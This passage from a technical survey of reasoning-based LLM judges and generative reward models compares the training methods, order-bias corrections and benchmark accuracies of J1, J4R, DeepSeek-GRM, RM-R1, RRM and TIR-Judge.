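EvalPlanner uses the same kind of data as J1, so comparing the two helps show what online reinforcement learning adds. At 70B, J1 leads by 3.4 points on JudgeBench, which is within sampling error, and by 2.7 on the much larger PPE Correctness. At 8B, it leads by 11.8 and 6.4 points, and EvalPlanner does no better than the model it was trained from. Online training apparently matters most for weak judges. The difference in prompts probably explains little of J1's lead, since an 8B J1 trained with an EvalPlanner-style prompt scored 44.3% on JudgeBench, slightly above the standard version.

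EvalPlanner's results also show that a gain on easier comparisons can be a poor guide to performance on hard pairs. Saha and colleagues trained one version on Llama-3.1-70B and one on Llama-3.3-70B. Training raised the first version's accuracy from 84.0% to 93.9% on the original RewardBench, a 2024 test that covers chat, safety and reasoning, but only from 50.3% to 50.9% on JudgeBench, a gain of two pairs. The second version, the one in the table, gained 8 points on JudgeBench but got one fewer coding pair right than its base model. This is roughly what one would expect if most of the training pairs train the judge to notice answers that miss the request.

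### Why imitating R1 didn't help

DeepSeek trained the distilled models in the table on 800,000 long outputs from R1, which scored 68.9% as a judge. Yet the 70B distilled model got nine fewer JudgeBench pairs right than the Llama model it started from. That difference is within sampling error, so the training may not have made the model worse, but the model clearly didn't gain R1's ability to judge hard pairs.

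The distilled 70B model did improve on RM-Bench, from 69.5% to 80.8%, so its reasoning helps with some comparisons. One explanation for the JudgeBench result is that it learned to write like R1 without learning to check as reliably. Imitation never tests the reasoning a model produces itself, whereas J1's training does, though only through the verdict. Alternatively, Whitehouse and colleagues' limit of 4,096 tokens per judgment may have cut off some long chains of reasoning before the verdict. Either way, J1-70B scored 14 points higher on JudgeBench, so training a model to produce long reasoning is not enough to make it a good judge.

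J1's reasoning is fairly short. During training, its length settled at around 500 tokens for the pairwise judges, a little less than the average JudgeBench answer, and at 300 to 400 for the pointwise judge. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a bonus for more varied output. The judgments became longer but more repetitive, and JudgeBench accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.4%.

### Changes to the reward and the format

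Whitehouse and colleagues varied the reward on the 8B model. With the standard reward, the model scored 42.0% on JudgeBench. Adding a reward for correct formatting lowered this to 40.3%. Penalizing wrong verdicts raised it from 42.0% to 44.9% but lowered the RM-Bench score from 73.4% to 70.8%. They concluded that rewarding correct verdicts alone works best overall.

But if the penalty only replaces a reward of 0 with −1, it shouldn't affect training. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1 and −1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Unless the training also used a third reward value, these two versions are the same experiment run twice, and the differences between them show how much the results vary by chance. Most of the other changes, including the choice of prompt and whether the judge outputs scores or a verdict, also changed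 the JudgeBench score by less than 3 points, so none of these results is strong evidence for one design over another.

Rewarding judges for being right in both orders made their verdicts more consistent, but the pairwise judges' verdicts still depend heavily on answer order. On PPE Correctness, swapping the answers changed J1-70B's verdict on 21.9% of pairs, and it was correct in both orders on 61.2%. The pointwise version's accuracy was 65.0%. It gave both answers the same score on 13.7% of pairs, and these ties count as errors.

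That makes the pointwise judge look better, but only the pairwise judge can lose points to order effects. With its ties broken at random, the pointwise judge would be about 71.9% accurate, compared with the pairwise judge's average of 72.6% in a single order. Seeing both answers together therefore gives J1-70B almost no advantage, even though it could use their disagreement to locate the error.

Voting helps the pointwise judge partly by breaking ties. Averaging 32 sampled scores per answer raised the 70B version from 64.9% to 74.8% on PPE Correctness. Tie-breaking by coin would already provide about 7 of those 10 points, which leaves around 3 for better judgment. (The published subject scores average 77.8%, so one of them, or the overall figure, must be wrong.)

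### J4R and the order of the answers

Salesforce's J4R, short for Judge for Reasoning, deals with order effects within GRPO. Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders of a pair as unrelated questions. If a judge always picks the first answer, all its verdicts are correct in one order and wrong in the other. The rewards within each group are therefore identical, so the advantages are zero and training never corrects this bias.

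Xu and colleagues call their solution Equivalent Initial State GRPO. It samples 16 judgments in each order and adds two advantages together:

$$\hat A = \frac{R - \bar R_{\text{both}}}{\sigma_{\text{both}}} + \frac{R - \bar R_{\text{order}}}{\sigma_{\text{order}}}$$

The first term compares a judgment with all 32 judgments, and the second compares it only with the 16 made in the same answer order. If a judge always picks the first answer, the second term is zero, but the first is +1 in the order where that answer is correct and −1 in the order where it is wrong. Training now makes the judge less likely to pick the first answer when it is wrong.

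For a judge with a weaker habit, suppose 12 of 16 verdicts are correct when the right answer comes first and 4 of 16 when it comes second:

| Right answer's position | Verdict | Compared within the order | Compared across both orders | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Correct (12) | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.58 |
| First | Wrong (4) | −1.73 | −1.00 | −2.73 |
| Second | Correct (4) | +1.73 | +1.00 | +2.73 |
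| Second | Wrong (12) | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.58 |

Both terms turned out to be necessary. With only the comparison across both orders, the judge scored the same on JudgeBench after training as before. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that the few correct verdicts in the harder order need strong reinforcement, and they get too little when GRPO compares them with the many correct verdicts in the easier order. (A bonus that every judgment in a group receives equally would have no effect at all, because GRPO subtracts the mean.)

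The main version of J4R is CompassJudger-7B, an existing small judge, trained further on roughly 10,000 pairs. Each pair has a right and a wrong answer to a question with an answer key, drawn from MATH or from ReClor, a set of logical reading-comprehension questions. These pairs are therefore closer to hard pairs than most of J1's training pairs are.

### ReasoningJudgeBench

Xu and colleagues also built a larger test, ReasoningJudgeBench, with 1,483 pairs. They followed JudgeBench's method, using 20 GPT-4o answers per question. For each question, they kept the pair whose answers were closest in length. GPT-4o produced only 15 usable pairs from the AIME mathematics competition, so they added some from GPT-4.1-mini.

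The set has 598 pairs on reasoning in several steps, 260 in mathematics, 300 on specialist knowledge and 325 on what they call everyday reasoning, such as judging causes or working out whom a pronoun refers to. JudgeBench has little of this last kind. These are some of the two-order accuracies:

| Judge | Several steps | Mathematics | Specialist knowledge | Everyday | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
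| CompassJudger-7B | 35.0 | 50.4 | 38.0 | 32.6 | 37.8 |
| J4R, from CompassJudger-7B | 43.8 | 61.2 | 42.3 | 36.9 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4o | 51.3 | 54.2 | 39.3 | 32.3 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.4 | 76.5 | 46.7 | 42.2 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.1 | 86.2 | 41.7 | 40.0 | 58.5 |
| o3-mini | 65.7 | 91.9 | 57.3 | 49.9 | 65.1 |
| o1 | 77.6 | 90.4 | 65.3 | 58.2 | 73.1 |

The results on this wider range of questions differ from those on JudgeBench. Mathematics is the only category in which R1 beats GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length by default. o1 beats GPT-4.1 in every category, but it gets only 58% of the everyday pairs right in both orders. Good results in mathematics evidently don't guarantee good judgment on questions in ordinary language.

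J4R gained the most in mathematics and multi-step reasoning, the areas its training questions came from. Nearly half the multi-step reasoning pairs use questions from ReClor's validation set. J4R didn't train on that set, but it did train on questions of the same kind.

### More consistent or more accurate?

On JudgeBench, J4R raised CompassJudger-7B from 49.1% to 56.9%. Xu and colleagues compared this with other ways of training the same judge on the same questions. They also report consistency, the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders, which readers can use to calculate the average single-order accuracy if every judgment contains a readable verdict.

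| Training | JudgeBench: two-order / consistency / single-order | ReasoningJudgeBench: two-order / consistency / single-order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 / 68.9 / 64.7 | 37.7 / 68.6 / 53.4 |
| Imitation of a larger model's judgments | 42.9 / 62.9 / 61.4 | 33.0 / 57.1 / 54.4 |
| DPO on a larger model's judgments | 46.6 / 68.3 / 62.4 | 38.8 / 69.7 / 54.0 |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 52.0 / 73.4 / 65.3 | 41.3 / 75.5 / 53.6 |
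| GRPO, both orders as separate items, twice the training time | 51.7 / 77.7 / 62.9 | 42.0 / 78.0 / 53.0 |
| J4R | 56.9 / 81.1 / 66.3 | 45.0 / 80.5 / 54.8 |

J4R has the best two-order score on both sets, but its single-order accuracy rose by only 1.6 points on JudgeBench and 1.4 on ReasoningJudgeBench. Nearly all of its gain in two-order score came from giving the same verdict in both orders more often. The untrained judge was right on 71% of the JudgeBench pairs it judged consistently, and J4R on 70%.

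Xu and colleagues see higher consistency as a sign that the judge is really assessing the answers, but the numbers fit almost as well with a judge that still guesses and now picks the same answer in both orders. J4R was consistent on 43 more JudgeBench pairs than the untrained judge and correct on 27 more, or 63%, which is somewhat better than the 50% that consistent guessing would give. So the judge probably learned something about correctness, but much less than the two-order scores suggest. On ReasoningJudgeBench, its single-order accuracy is 54.8%, still close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o ties with J4R on the two-order score there but reaches 58.5% in a single order, even though the set consists mostly of GPT-4o's own answers.

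Training the judge on a larger model's judgments made it worse on JudgeBench. The larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, is a weak judge of hard pairs. Xu and colleagues drew 20 of its judgments per pair and selected from those with correct verdicts. Even random guessing would almost always produce at least one correct verdict in 20 tries, so many of the judgments used for training could have been right by luck.

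J4R is small and writes about 270 tokens per judgment, so 30 of its judgments use roughly as much computation as one by RM-R1-32B, a larger judge that also learned by reinforcement learning and writes about 1,800 tokens. Taking a majority vote over 30 judgments raised J4R's two-order accuracy on JudgeBench to 64.9%, compared with 54.3% for RM-R1-32B, and 9 votes gave 64.1%. In the same experiments, o3-mini reached 76.3% and o1 83.7% without voting.

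## DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1: reward models that write their own criteria

J1 and J4R reward a judge for correct verdicts and mostly leave the method to the judge. Two other designs from the spring of 2025 prescribe more of the method. DeepSeek-GRM, which DeepSeek presented in April, writes a list of criteria for each question and grades the answers against it. A month later, *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented a model that does this only for conversational questions. When a question has a right answer, RM-R1 solves it first and then compares both answers with its own solution.

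### How DeepSeek-GRM reaches a score

DeepSeek-GRM reads a question with one or more answers and first writes a set of principles, which are criteria for that question. It then critiques each answer against those principles and ends with a score from 1 to 10 for each answer, which a program extracts. Because every answer gets its own score, the same format works for a single answer, a pair or a longer list.

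In a preliminary test, DeepSeek's researchers found that letting a model write its own principles hardly changed its accuracy. Accuracy rose when they kept only the principles that had led to correct scores. They therefore trained the model in two stages to write principles of that kind.

The first stage is rejective fine-tuning. The researchers sample several critiques of each training item and discard those whose scores favor the wrong answer. They also drop items on which every critique is right, since the model has nothing to learn from them. They then train the model to imitate the remaining critiques. For some samples, the prompt reveals which answer is better. The resulting critiques sometimes skip the checking, especially on reasoning questions, because the model can praise the better answer without verifying it.

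The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. With Sᵢ as the score of answer i and S* as the score of the answer labeled best, the reward for a critique is

$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S^{*} > S_i \text{ for every other answer } i \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so a tie counts as a failure. Nothing in this rule looks at the principles. Training reinforces good ones only because they lead to correct scores more often. According to the figures that Chen and colleagues collected, this stage raised the model's accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench from 79.2% to 83.8%, and its overall score from 84.5% to 86.0%.

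DeepSeek-GRM can also use more computation on each judgment by sampling many critiques, each with new principles, and adding up the scores. Suppose three critiques score answers A and B at 7–7, 8–6 and 6–7. The totals are 21 and 20, so A wins, although the first critique alone would have produced a tie.

Simple addition gives a careless critique as much weight as a careful one. To fix this, DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta reward model, on critiques already known to be right or wrong. It is a scalar reward model that reads the question, the answers and a critique, and estimates whether the critique's scores pick the right answer. Only the scores from the highest-rated critiques are then added up. If the meta reward model rejected the third critique in the example, A would win by 15 to 13.

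### A scalar model trained on the same pairs

DeepSeek also trained a scalar reward model of the same size, 27 billion parameters, on the same 237,000 preference pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues reprint DeepSeek's results on PPE Correctness, here as single-order accuracies in percent:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Science | Code | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 68.8 | 73.2 | 56.8 | 68.8 | 66.0 | 66.7 |
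| DeepSeek-GRM, one critique | 64.8 | 68.8 | 55.6 | 50.1 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 critiques, filtered | 68.1 | 70.0 | 56.9 | 50.8 | 70.4 | 63.2 |

The scalar model beats a single critique in every subject, by 6.9 points on average. It also beats 32 filtered critiques by 3.5 points, using a small fraction of the compute. If anything, the comparison favors DeepSeek-GRM, which had an extra fine-tuning stage that Whitehouse and colleagues put at 1.27 million examples.

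The scalar model's remaining lead comes entirely from code. Without code, it averages 66.2% and the filtered critiques average 66.4%. On code, DeepSeek-GRM does no better than random guessing, whether it uses one critique or 32. With about 510 prompts per subject, the 18-point gap in code is far too large to be noise, but a gap of about a point in science could easily be noise.

Filtered voting helped most with precise instruction following, which rose by 10.6 points, while no other subject gained more than 3.3. This makes sense because when a request sets a word limit or bans commas, a good list of criteria is practically the test of correctness, and the model only has to check each item. Criteria don't help much with a hard pair in mathematics. For example, the two answers to JudgeBench's noisy-channel question would score equally on formula, clarity and arithmetic, because they differ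 only in the signal power they use.

More votes can't make up for that, because critiques that all skip the decisive step will tend to make the same mistake. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) lists results for 32 unfiltered critiques in knowledge, mathematics and science. They average 63.6%, compared with 63.1% for one critique and 65.0% for 32 filtered ones. Most of the small gain from one critique to 32 filtered ones came from the filter, which is itself a scalar model.

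These results don't show that scalar models are good at judging correctness. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, another scalar model, scores 69.1% on code and 46.2% on mathematics in PPE Correctness, but 50.0% on code and 83.9% on mathematics in JudgeBench. What such a model picks up on depends heavily on the set of pairs. The safer conclusion, on this evidence, is that a critique that doesn't solve the problem adds nothing to what a scalar model of the same size can learn from the same pairs.

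### RM-R1: criteria for chat, a solution for reasoning

RM-R1 prompts the judge to first classify the question as "chat" or "reasoning". For a chat question, the judge writes weighted criteria, justifies them and compares the answers on each. For a reasoning question, it writes its own solution and uses it to evaluate both answers. Chen and colleagues argue that correctness is nearly all that matters on reasoning questions, so general criteria are less useful than knowing the answer.

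The main version of RM-R1 starts from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 instruction models and is trained in two stages. In the first, distillation, Claude-3.7-Sonnet wrote reasoning for just under 9,000 pairs. About a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, mostly on difficult chat questions. OpenAI's o3 then received the faulty reasoning with the correct verdict and wrote a corrected version. Giving o3 the verdict carries the same risk that DeepSeek ran into with its revealed answers. The second stage is GRPO on about 64,000 pairs, with seven judgments per pair and a reward that depends only on the verdict, as in J1. A second version starts from the Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1 and goes directly to reinforcement learning.

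Chen and colleagues also removed roughly 30% of a widely used preference set from the company Skywork before training on it. In the removed pairs, mostly mathematics and code, every rejected answer contained a chat-formatting marker that no accepted answer had, so a judge could have earned full reward by looking for the marker.

That example also shows a limit of RM-R1's theoretical argument for reinforcement learning. Suppose a shortcut, such as preferring the tidier answer, disagrees with the correct choice in a share δ of all cases, but in a smaller share ε of the examples chosen for imitation, because the selection dropped the failures. Imitation then penalizes the shortcut by only ε, while reinforcement learning penalizes it by δ. If ε is 0.01%, there is a 42% chance that 8,700 examples contain no case that contradicts the shortcut. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the training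 pairs for reinforcement learning include cases where the shortcut fails. There were no such cases for the Skywork marker, so δ would also have been zero. RM-R1's own distillation set also fits poorly with the assumption that failures were dropped, because o3 repaired them instead.

### What each part of the training adds

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of their method on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. These are accuracies on RewardBench, an easier test than JudgeBench:

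| Version | Hard chat | Reasoning | Average of all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 81.5 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| The same, with criteria for every question | 82.5 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| The same, with criteria for chat and a solution for reasoning | 82.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Full RM-R1, with distillation first | 83.1 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

RM-R1 concludes that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient and that distillation improves every kind of question. The reasoning scores don't support either claim very well. Reinforcement learning alone accounted for 8.1 of the 8.9 points gained. Adding criteria changed nothing, having the judge solve the question first added 2.1 points, and distillation lowered the score by 1.1. The margin of error on these differences is about 1.5 points, so the gain from solving first is probably real, but the loss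 from distillation may not be.

Distillation seems to make training more reliable. When Chen and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model without it, the judgments grew steadily longer, and then the reward dropped sharply near the end of training. When they distilled first, the reward rose smoothly.

They also trained the 32B model on the full set of pairs to give only a verdict. It scored 75.4% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.1% for RM-R1. The difference was larger on RMB, a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, where it scored 65.9% against 73.0%, so writing before the verdict also helps on questions without a right answer.

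An example about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease shows how the criteria affect a judge's choice. A judge trained without distillation weighted relevance, coverage and clarity, and chose the longer list of symptoms. RM-R1 gave accuracy the largest weight, 40%, and chose the other answer, partly because it considered vision loss atypical of the disease. But retinal damage is a well-known complication. A judge that gives accuracy the most weight still needs the medical knowledge to assess it.

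### Mathematics and code on RM-Bench

The strongest evidence for having the judge solve the question comes from RM-Bench, where researchers normally score each comparison in only one order. "Hard" is again the accuracy on comparisons where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

| Judge | Mathematics | Code | Hard, all subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | 65.6 | 56.8 | 44.8 | 70.9 |
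| Gemini-1.5-Pro, prompted | 73.9 | 63.7 | 64.7 | 75.2 |
| RM-R1 from Qwen-2.5, 7B | 67.0 | 54.6 | 59.7 | 70.2 |
| RM-R1 from R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 83.9 | 56.2 | 68.1 | 72.4 |
| RM-R1 from Qwen-2.5, 32B | 80.2 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 79.1 |
| RM-R1 from R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 91.8 | 74.1 | 76.7 | 83.9 |

The best RM-R1 model scores 91.8% in mathematics, almost 18 points more than Gemini-1.5-Pro. It is also much harder to mislead with formatting than the scalar model. Its accuracy falls from 89.5% on easy comparisons to 76.7% on hard ones, while the scalar model's falls from 91.8% to 44.8%.

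RM-R1's performance on mathematics depends mainly on the model it started from. The 7B version built on an R1-distilled model beats the 32B version built on ordinary Qwen. DeepSeek's distillation used about 90 times as many examples as Chen and colleagues' did. Being better at solving problems directly helps a judge that compares answers with its own solution.

These scores are therefore partly due to DeepSeek's distillation rather than RM-R1's training. In Whitehouse and colleagues' tests, an R1-distilled Llama-70B scored 80.8% on RM-Bench without any training as a judge. R1 itself scored 88.6%, well above any version of RM-R1.

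The small distilled judge was strong in mathematics but got 56.2% on code. This is consistent with the trouble that models that program well had with JudgeBench's coding pairs. A high RM-Bench score doesn't guarantee good results on harder pairs. RM-R1-32B got 54.3% on JudgeBench when Xu and colleagues tested it with each pair in both orders.

### Reward Reasoning Models

*Reward Reasoning Model*, also from May 2025, uses a simpler design. Its judges, called RRMs, start from the same R1-distilled Qwen models and learn only by GRPO, with a reward of 1 or −1. A fixed prompt gives them general criteria, such as accuracy and level of detail, instead of having them write criteria for each question, and it leaves the form of the reasoning open. The training set has about 420,000 pairs, many more than RM-R1's, and 180,000 of them come from questions whose answers a program can check.

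Despite these differences, the two 32B models score about the same on RewardBench, with 91.2% for the RRM and 90.9% for the RM-R1 built on the same starting model. On the reasoning section, the RRM leads 98.3% to 96.8%. A starting model that can already reason at length evidently doesn't need a special procedure for writing criteria.

The RRM experiments also include DirectJudge, which is trained on the same pairs from the same starting models but gives only a verdict. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the RRM beats DirectJudge by 10.5 points at 7B and by 7.4 at 32B, where its error rate is 1.7% compared with 9.1%. Reasoning hardly helps on the other parts. The 32B RRM is 4 points behind DirectJudge on hard chat, and the 7B RRM is almost 5 points behind on safety. Overall, the 32B RRM leads by only 0.8 points.

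This is the opposite of what DeepSeek found with its scalar model, and the likely reason is that an RRM works on the problem and DeepSeek-GRM mostly describes the answers. Single-order results on three subjects of PPE Correctness fit that explanation:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's scalar model, 27B | 68.8 | 73.2 | 56.8 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B, 32 filtered critiques | 68.1 | 70.0 | 56.9 | 65.0 |
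| RRM, 7B, one judgment | 66.5 | 88.0 | 57.9 | 70.8 |
| RRM, 32B, one judgment | 80.5 | 94.3 | 67.4 | 80.7 |

(The published average for the 7B RRM is 70.3, which doesn't match its three scores.) The 7B RRM beats both DeepSeek models by about 15 points or more in mathematics, where it can work out the answer, but is no better in knowledge. The pairs from checkable questions can't explain this, because the 7B model's training mixture left them out. A better starting model could explain at least part of it, since DeepSeek built its two models on Google's Gemma-2-27B, which wasn't trained on R1's reasoning.

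There is weak evidence, however, that the RRM learned to compare answers instead of solving questions. Its reasoning contained more phrases associated with comparing and rechecking than that of the model it started from, but phrases associated with breaking down the problem appeared in only half as many judgments (8.4% instead of 16.9%). Counting words like "wait" is a crude way to measure what a model is doing, so this would be worth testing directly.

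Both papers found that accuracy rises with the length of reasoning allowed. *Reward Reasoning Model* tested this by cutting off a finished model's reasoning at various limits, so some of the accuracy lost at short limits comes from interrupting a judge that wasn't trained to reason briefly. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate 14B judge for each limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and accuracy still rose with the limit.

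Voting adds less. Five votes raise the 32B RRM's score from 80.7% to 81.7% on the three PPE subjects. When the model picked the best of eight solutions to a math problem through a knockout tournament of seven comparisons, it succeeded 90.0% of the time. Repeating each comparison eight times raised that to 90.4%.

### Against the models of 2026

Generative reward models of 2026 improve on these designs mostly by being smaller or using less compute. *CE-RM* (2026) writes criteria as DeepSeek-GRM does, but applies one set to every answer to a question. Its 4-billion-parameter model outperforms much larger pairwise models on common benchmarks. E-GRM, from *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), writes out its reasoning only when the model is uncertain. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeCert, an 8B judge whose training also accounts for how well the critique supports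 the verdict, and compares it with R-Align-8B, another judge with supervised critiques.

The table gives single-order accuracy on RM-Bench, averaged over its four subjects, and two-order accuracy on JudgeBench.

| Model | Year | RM-Bench mathematics | RM-Bench code | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, R1-distilled, 7B | 2025 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 72.4 | – |
| RM-R1, Qwen-2.5, 14B | 2025 | 75.4 | 60.6 | 76.1 | – |
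| RM-R1, Qwen-2.5, 32B | 2025 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 79.1 | – |
| RM-R1, R1-distilled, 32B | 2025 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 83.9 | – |
| R-Align-8B | 2026 | 68.8 | 59.2 | 72.8 | 48.6 |
| DeCert, Qwen3, 8B | 2026 | 70.9 | 64.6 | 76.2 | 52.0 |
| E-GRM, Qwen, 32B | 2026 | 80.0 | – | 79.2 | – |

DeCert does as well overall as an RM-R1 almost twice its size, and E-GRM matches the RM-R1 built on ordinary Qwen at 32B. In mathematics, neither comes near the best RM-R1, and DeCert is 13 points behind even the 7B distilled version, perhaps because its training pairs are open-ended comparisons. Overall scores on RM-Bench can therefore improve from one year to the next while scores in mathematics, the part that depends most on solving problems, get worse. In October 2026, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues reported in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* that a 26-billion-parameter judge beats a general model nine times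 larger on RM-Bench, so specialized training can still help.

General models have improved quickly too. In *R-Align* (2026), the 32B RRM scored 88.5% on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, and Qwen3-14B, a general model less than half its size, scored 87.9%. The strongest general models score much higher than specialized judges. DeCert's 52.0% on JudgeBench corresponds to at most 76% when each pair is judged in a single order, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 93.1%.

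## TIR-Judge: a judge that can run code

RM-R1 and the other judges described so far do all their checking in text. That is risky when a comparison depends on an exact count, a long calculation or the behaviour of a program, because the judge has to produce every intermediate result itself, and one slip can reverse the verdict. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge a Python interpreter and trained it by reinforcement learning to use it. They call it TIR-Judge, after "tool-integrated reasoning". (The first author, Ran Xu, is not the Xu of J4R.)

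One of the paper's examples asks for a letter to a friend, all in capitals, with at least 40 uses of the letter O. Answer A meets both requirements, with 58 Os, while Answer B has 60 but includes some lower-case letters. Qwen3-8B, counting in text, found one O in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, and two in the next sentence, which has five. It gave A's total as 23, although its own line counts add up to 26. It then counted 20 for B, yet judged that B had more and chose it. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of Python that counted the Os and compared each answer with its upper-case version, and it chose A.

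Tracing a program by reading it is unreliable too. On the coding pairs of *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), judges that don't reason at length score below 60%, while guessing would score 50%. A judge prompt in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) forbids the judge to execute code mentally. Stronger models still miss errors that a test would expose. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex read 191 formal specifications (precise statements of what a program must do) and accepted 49 of them. All 191 had failed at least one test case.

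### The judging loop

TIR-Judge alternates between reasoning and running code. In round k it writes some reasoning r, then a program c, and the interpreter returns the output o. All three join the record s that the judge reads before its next step:

$$s_k = s_{k-1} \oplus r_k \oplus c_k \oplus o_k$$

Here ⊕ means joining text. The judge may run up to three programs, each starting afresh. If one crashes, the judge sees only the last line of the error message. The judge ends by giving a verdict, which is either a score from 1 to 10 for a single answer (the pointwise format) or the name of the best answer in a pair or longer list.

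The rounding task from RM-Bench, where the wrong answer relies on Python's built-in function, shows how little code a hard pair can need. A judge could run this:

```python
def answer_a(x):
    return int(x + 0.5) if x >= 0 else int(x - 0.5)

def answer_b(x):
    return round(x)

for x in (14.5, 15.5, -14.5):
    print(x, answer_a(x), answer_b(x))
```

The program prints 15 and 14 for the first number, 16 and 16 for the second, and −15 and −14 for the third. The task says that 14.5 must become 15, so B is wrong. But the judge had to pick a useful input. If it had tried only 15.5, the two answers would have looked equally good.

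### Training data and reward

The training set has 26,361 items: 8,036 in mathematics, 6,472 in code, 3,590 in other reasoning, 3,263 in precise instruction following, 4,000 in general helpfulness and 1,000 in safety. Of these, 12,450 are pointwise, 12,450 are pairwise, and 1,461 are lists with one right answer and three to five wrong ones. For many of the mathematics, reasoning and instruction items, Ran Xu and colleagues sampled answers from small open models and checked them automatically. Judges trained only on chat or only on reasoning did poorly on the other kinds of question.

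Training uses a variant of GRPO, with a reward that has three parts:

$$R = R_c \times \big(0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \mathbb{1}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\big)$$

R_c is 1 if the verdict is correct. R_t is 1 if every program ran without error and the judge made at most three calls. R_f is 1 if the output follows the required format. On safety and helpfulness items, R_f also requires that the judge run no code. A wrong verdict therefore earns 0. A correct verdict earns 0.1 if a program crashed and 1 if R_t and R_f are both 1.

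The gap between 0.1 and 1 matters a lot when GRPO compares the judgments in a group. Suppose four of eight judgments earn 1, two earn 0.1 and two earn 0. The advantages are then +1.00, −0.89 and −1.10, so training discourages a correct verdict with a crashed program almost as strongly as a wrong verdict. If no judgment in the group earns 1, those that earn 0.1 get positive advantages, so a judge that can't yet write working code still learns from its correct verdicts.

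The reward does not depend on whether the program tested anything relevant. A judge that runs a pointless program and then guesses correctly earns full reward, so TIR-Judge's training, like J1's, rewards lucky guesses.

### With and without a teacher

Ran Xu and colleagues first trained TIR-Judge-Distill to imitate about 10,000 judgments by Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, which could also run code. They used only judgments with correct verdicts, then trained the judge further by reinforcement learning.

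TIR-Judge-Zero is trained without a teacher model. It starts with reinforcement learning, then samples four judgments per item. At most one is kept, which must be correct, well formatted and free of code errors, with preference for short judgments that make few tool calls. The original model learns to imitate the kept judgments and then goes through reinforcement learning again. Ran Xu and colleagues ran this cycle twice.

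On PPE Correctness, the 4B Zero version scored 76.3% and the 4B Distill version 71.3%. With 8 billion parameters, Zero scored 75.7% and Distill 73.0%. Each 8B version won three of the six pairwise benchmarks. A teacher is evidently not necessary, but the comparison doesn't show that distillation hurts, because the 8B Zero version got 23 hours of reinforcement learning and Distill got 8.5.

### Which categories gain

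The table compares the 8B Zero version with the model it started from, that same starting model when allowed to run code without being trained to, and two text-only judges of similar size. All scores are percentages, with each pair shown in one random order.

| Test and category | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with code | RRM-7B | RM-R1, R1-distilled, 7B | TIR-Judge-Zero, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE: knowledge | 73.8 | 72.0 | 66.5 | 67.3 | 76.6 |
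| PPE: mathematics | 80.2 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 91.2 | 94.0 |
| PPE: science | 57.3 | 56.0 | 57.9 | 62.6 | 58.5 |
| PPE: code | 57.8 | 54.3 | 61.2 | 60.5 | 68.8 |
| PPE: instructions | 58.4 | 60.8 | 53.6 | 53.0 | 80.8 |
| RM-Bench: chat | 78.6 | 77.5 | 58.4 | 64.0 | 80.1 |
| RM-Bench: mathematics | 82.9 | 82.4 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 91.9 |
| RM-Bench: code | 61.6 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 56.2 | 69.0 |
| RM-Bench: safety | 88.6 | 88.3 | 84.9 | 85.3 | 93.9 |
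| JudgeBench: knowledge | 65.4 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 66.0 |
| JudgeBench: reasoning | 67.0 | 63.9 | 64.2 | 62.2 | 75.3 |
| JudgeBench: mathematics | 75.0 | 78.2 | 83.2 | 82.1 | 81.8 |
| JudgeBench: code | 66.3 | 61.0 | 61.9 | 71.4 | 73.2 |

TIR-Judge improves most on instruction following, by 22 points over the starting model, because a program can check a word limit or a banned letter perfectly. The training set also contains many constraints of this kind. In mathematics and code, the judge gains between 7 and 14 points on the two larger tests. It gains at most 3 points in knowledge and science, and the 7B RM-R1 scores higher than TIR-Judge in science.

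On JudgeBench as a whole, TIR-Judge scores 72.0% and its starting model 67.5%, a difference within sampling error for a set this small. The 4B version's gain, from 63.9% to 73.7%, is more convincing. (Neither figure is comparable to J1-8B's 42.0%, which stands in the same published table but is a two-order score.)

Ran Xu and colleagues point out that their 8B judge matches text-only 32B judges in its average score on PPE Correctness. That average depends on the instruction-following results. On the other four subjects, the 32B RM-R1 averages 78.8% and TIR-Judge 74.5%. Even on code, RM-R1, which can't run code, leads by 74.6% to 68.8%.

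### How much of this comes from running code

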